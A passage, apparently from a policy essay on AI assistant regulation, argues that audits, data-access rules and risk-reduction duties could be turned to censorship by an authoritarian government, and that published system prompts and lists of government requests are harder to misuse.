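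The objection applies to some safeguards more than others. An audit that detects departures from neutrality can also detect departures from the party line if the expected answers are changed, and China's technical standard already requires developers to keep banks of test questions. A government without independent courts could demand the same data access that European researchers have and use it to learn what its citizens are asking. Published system prompts and lists of government requests are much less useful to a censor, because they expose the people giving the orders.

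Duties to reduce risk are the easiest to use against their intended purpose. In the hypothetical country, a regulator loyal to the governing party could classify evidence of electoral fraud as a risk to public debate and order the assistant's developer to remove it.
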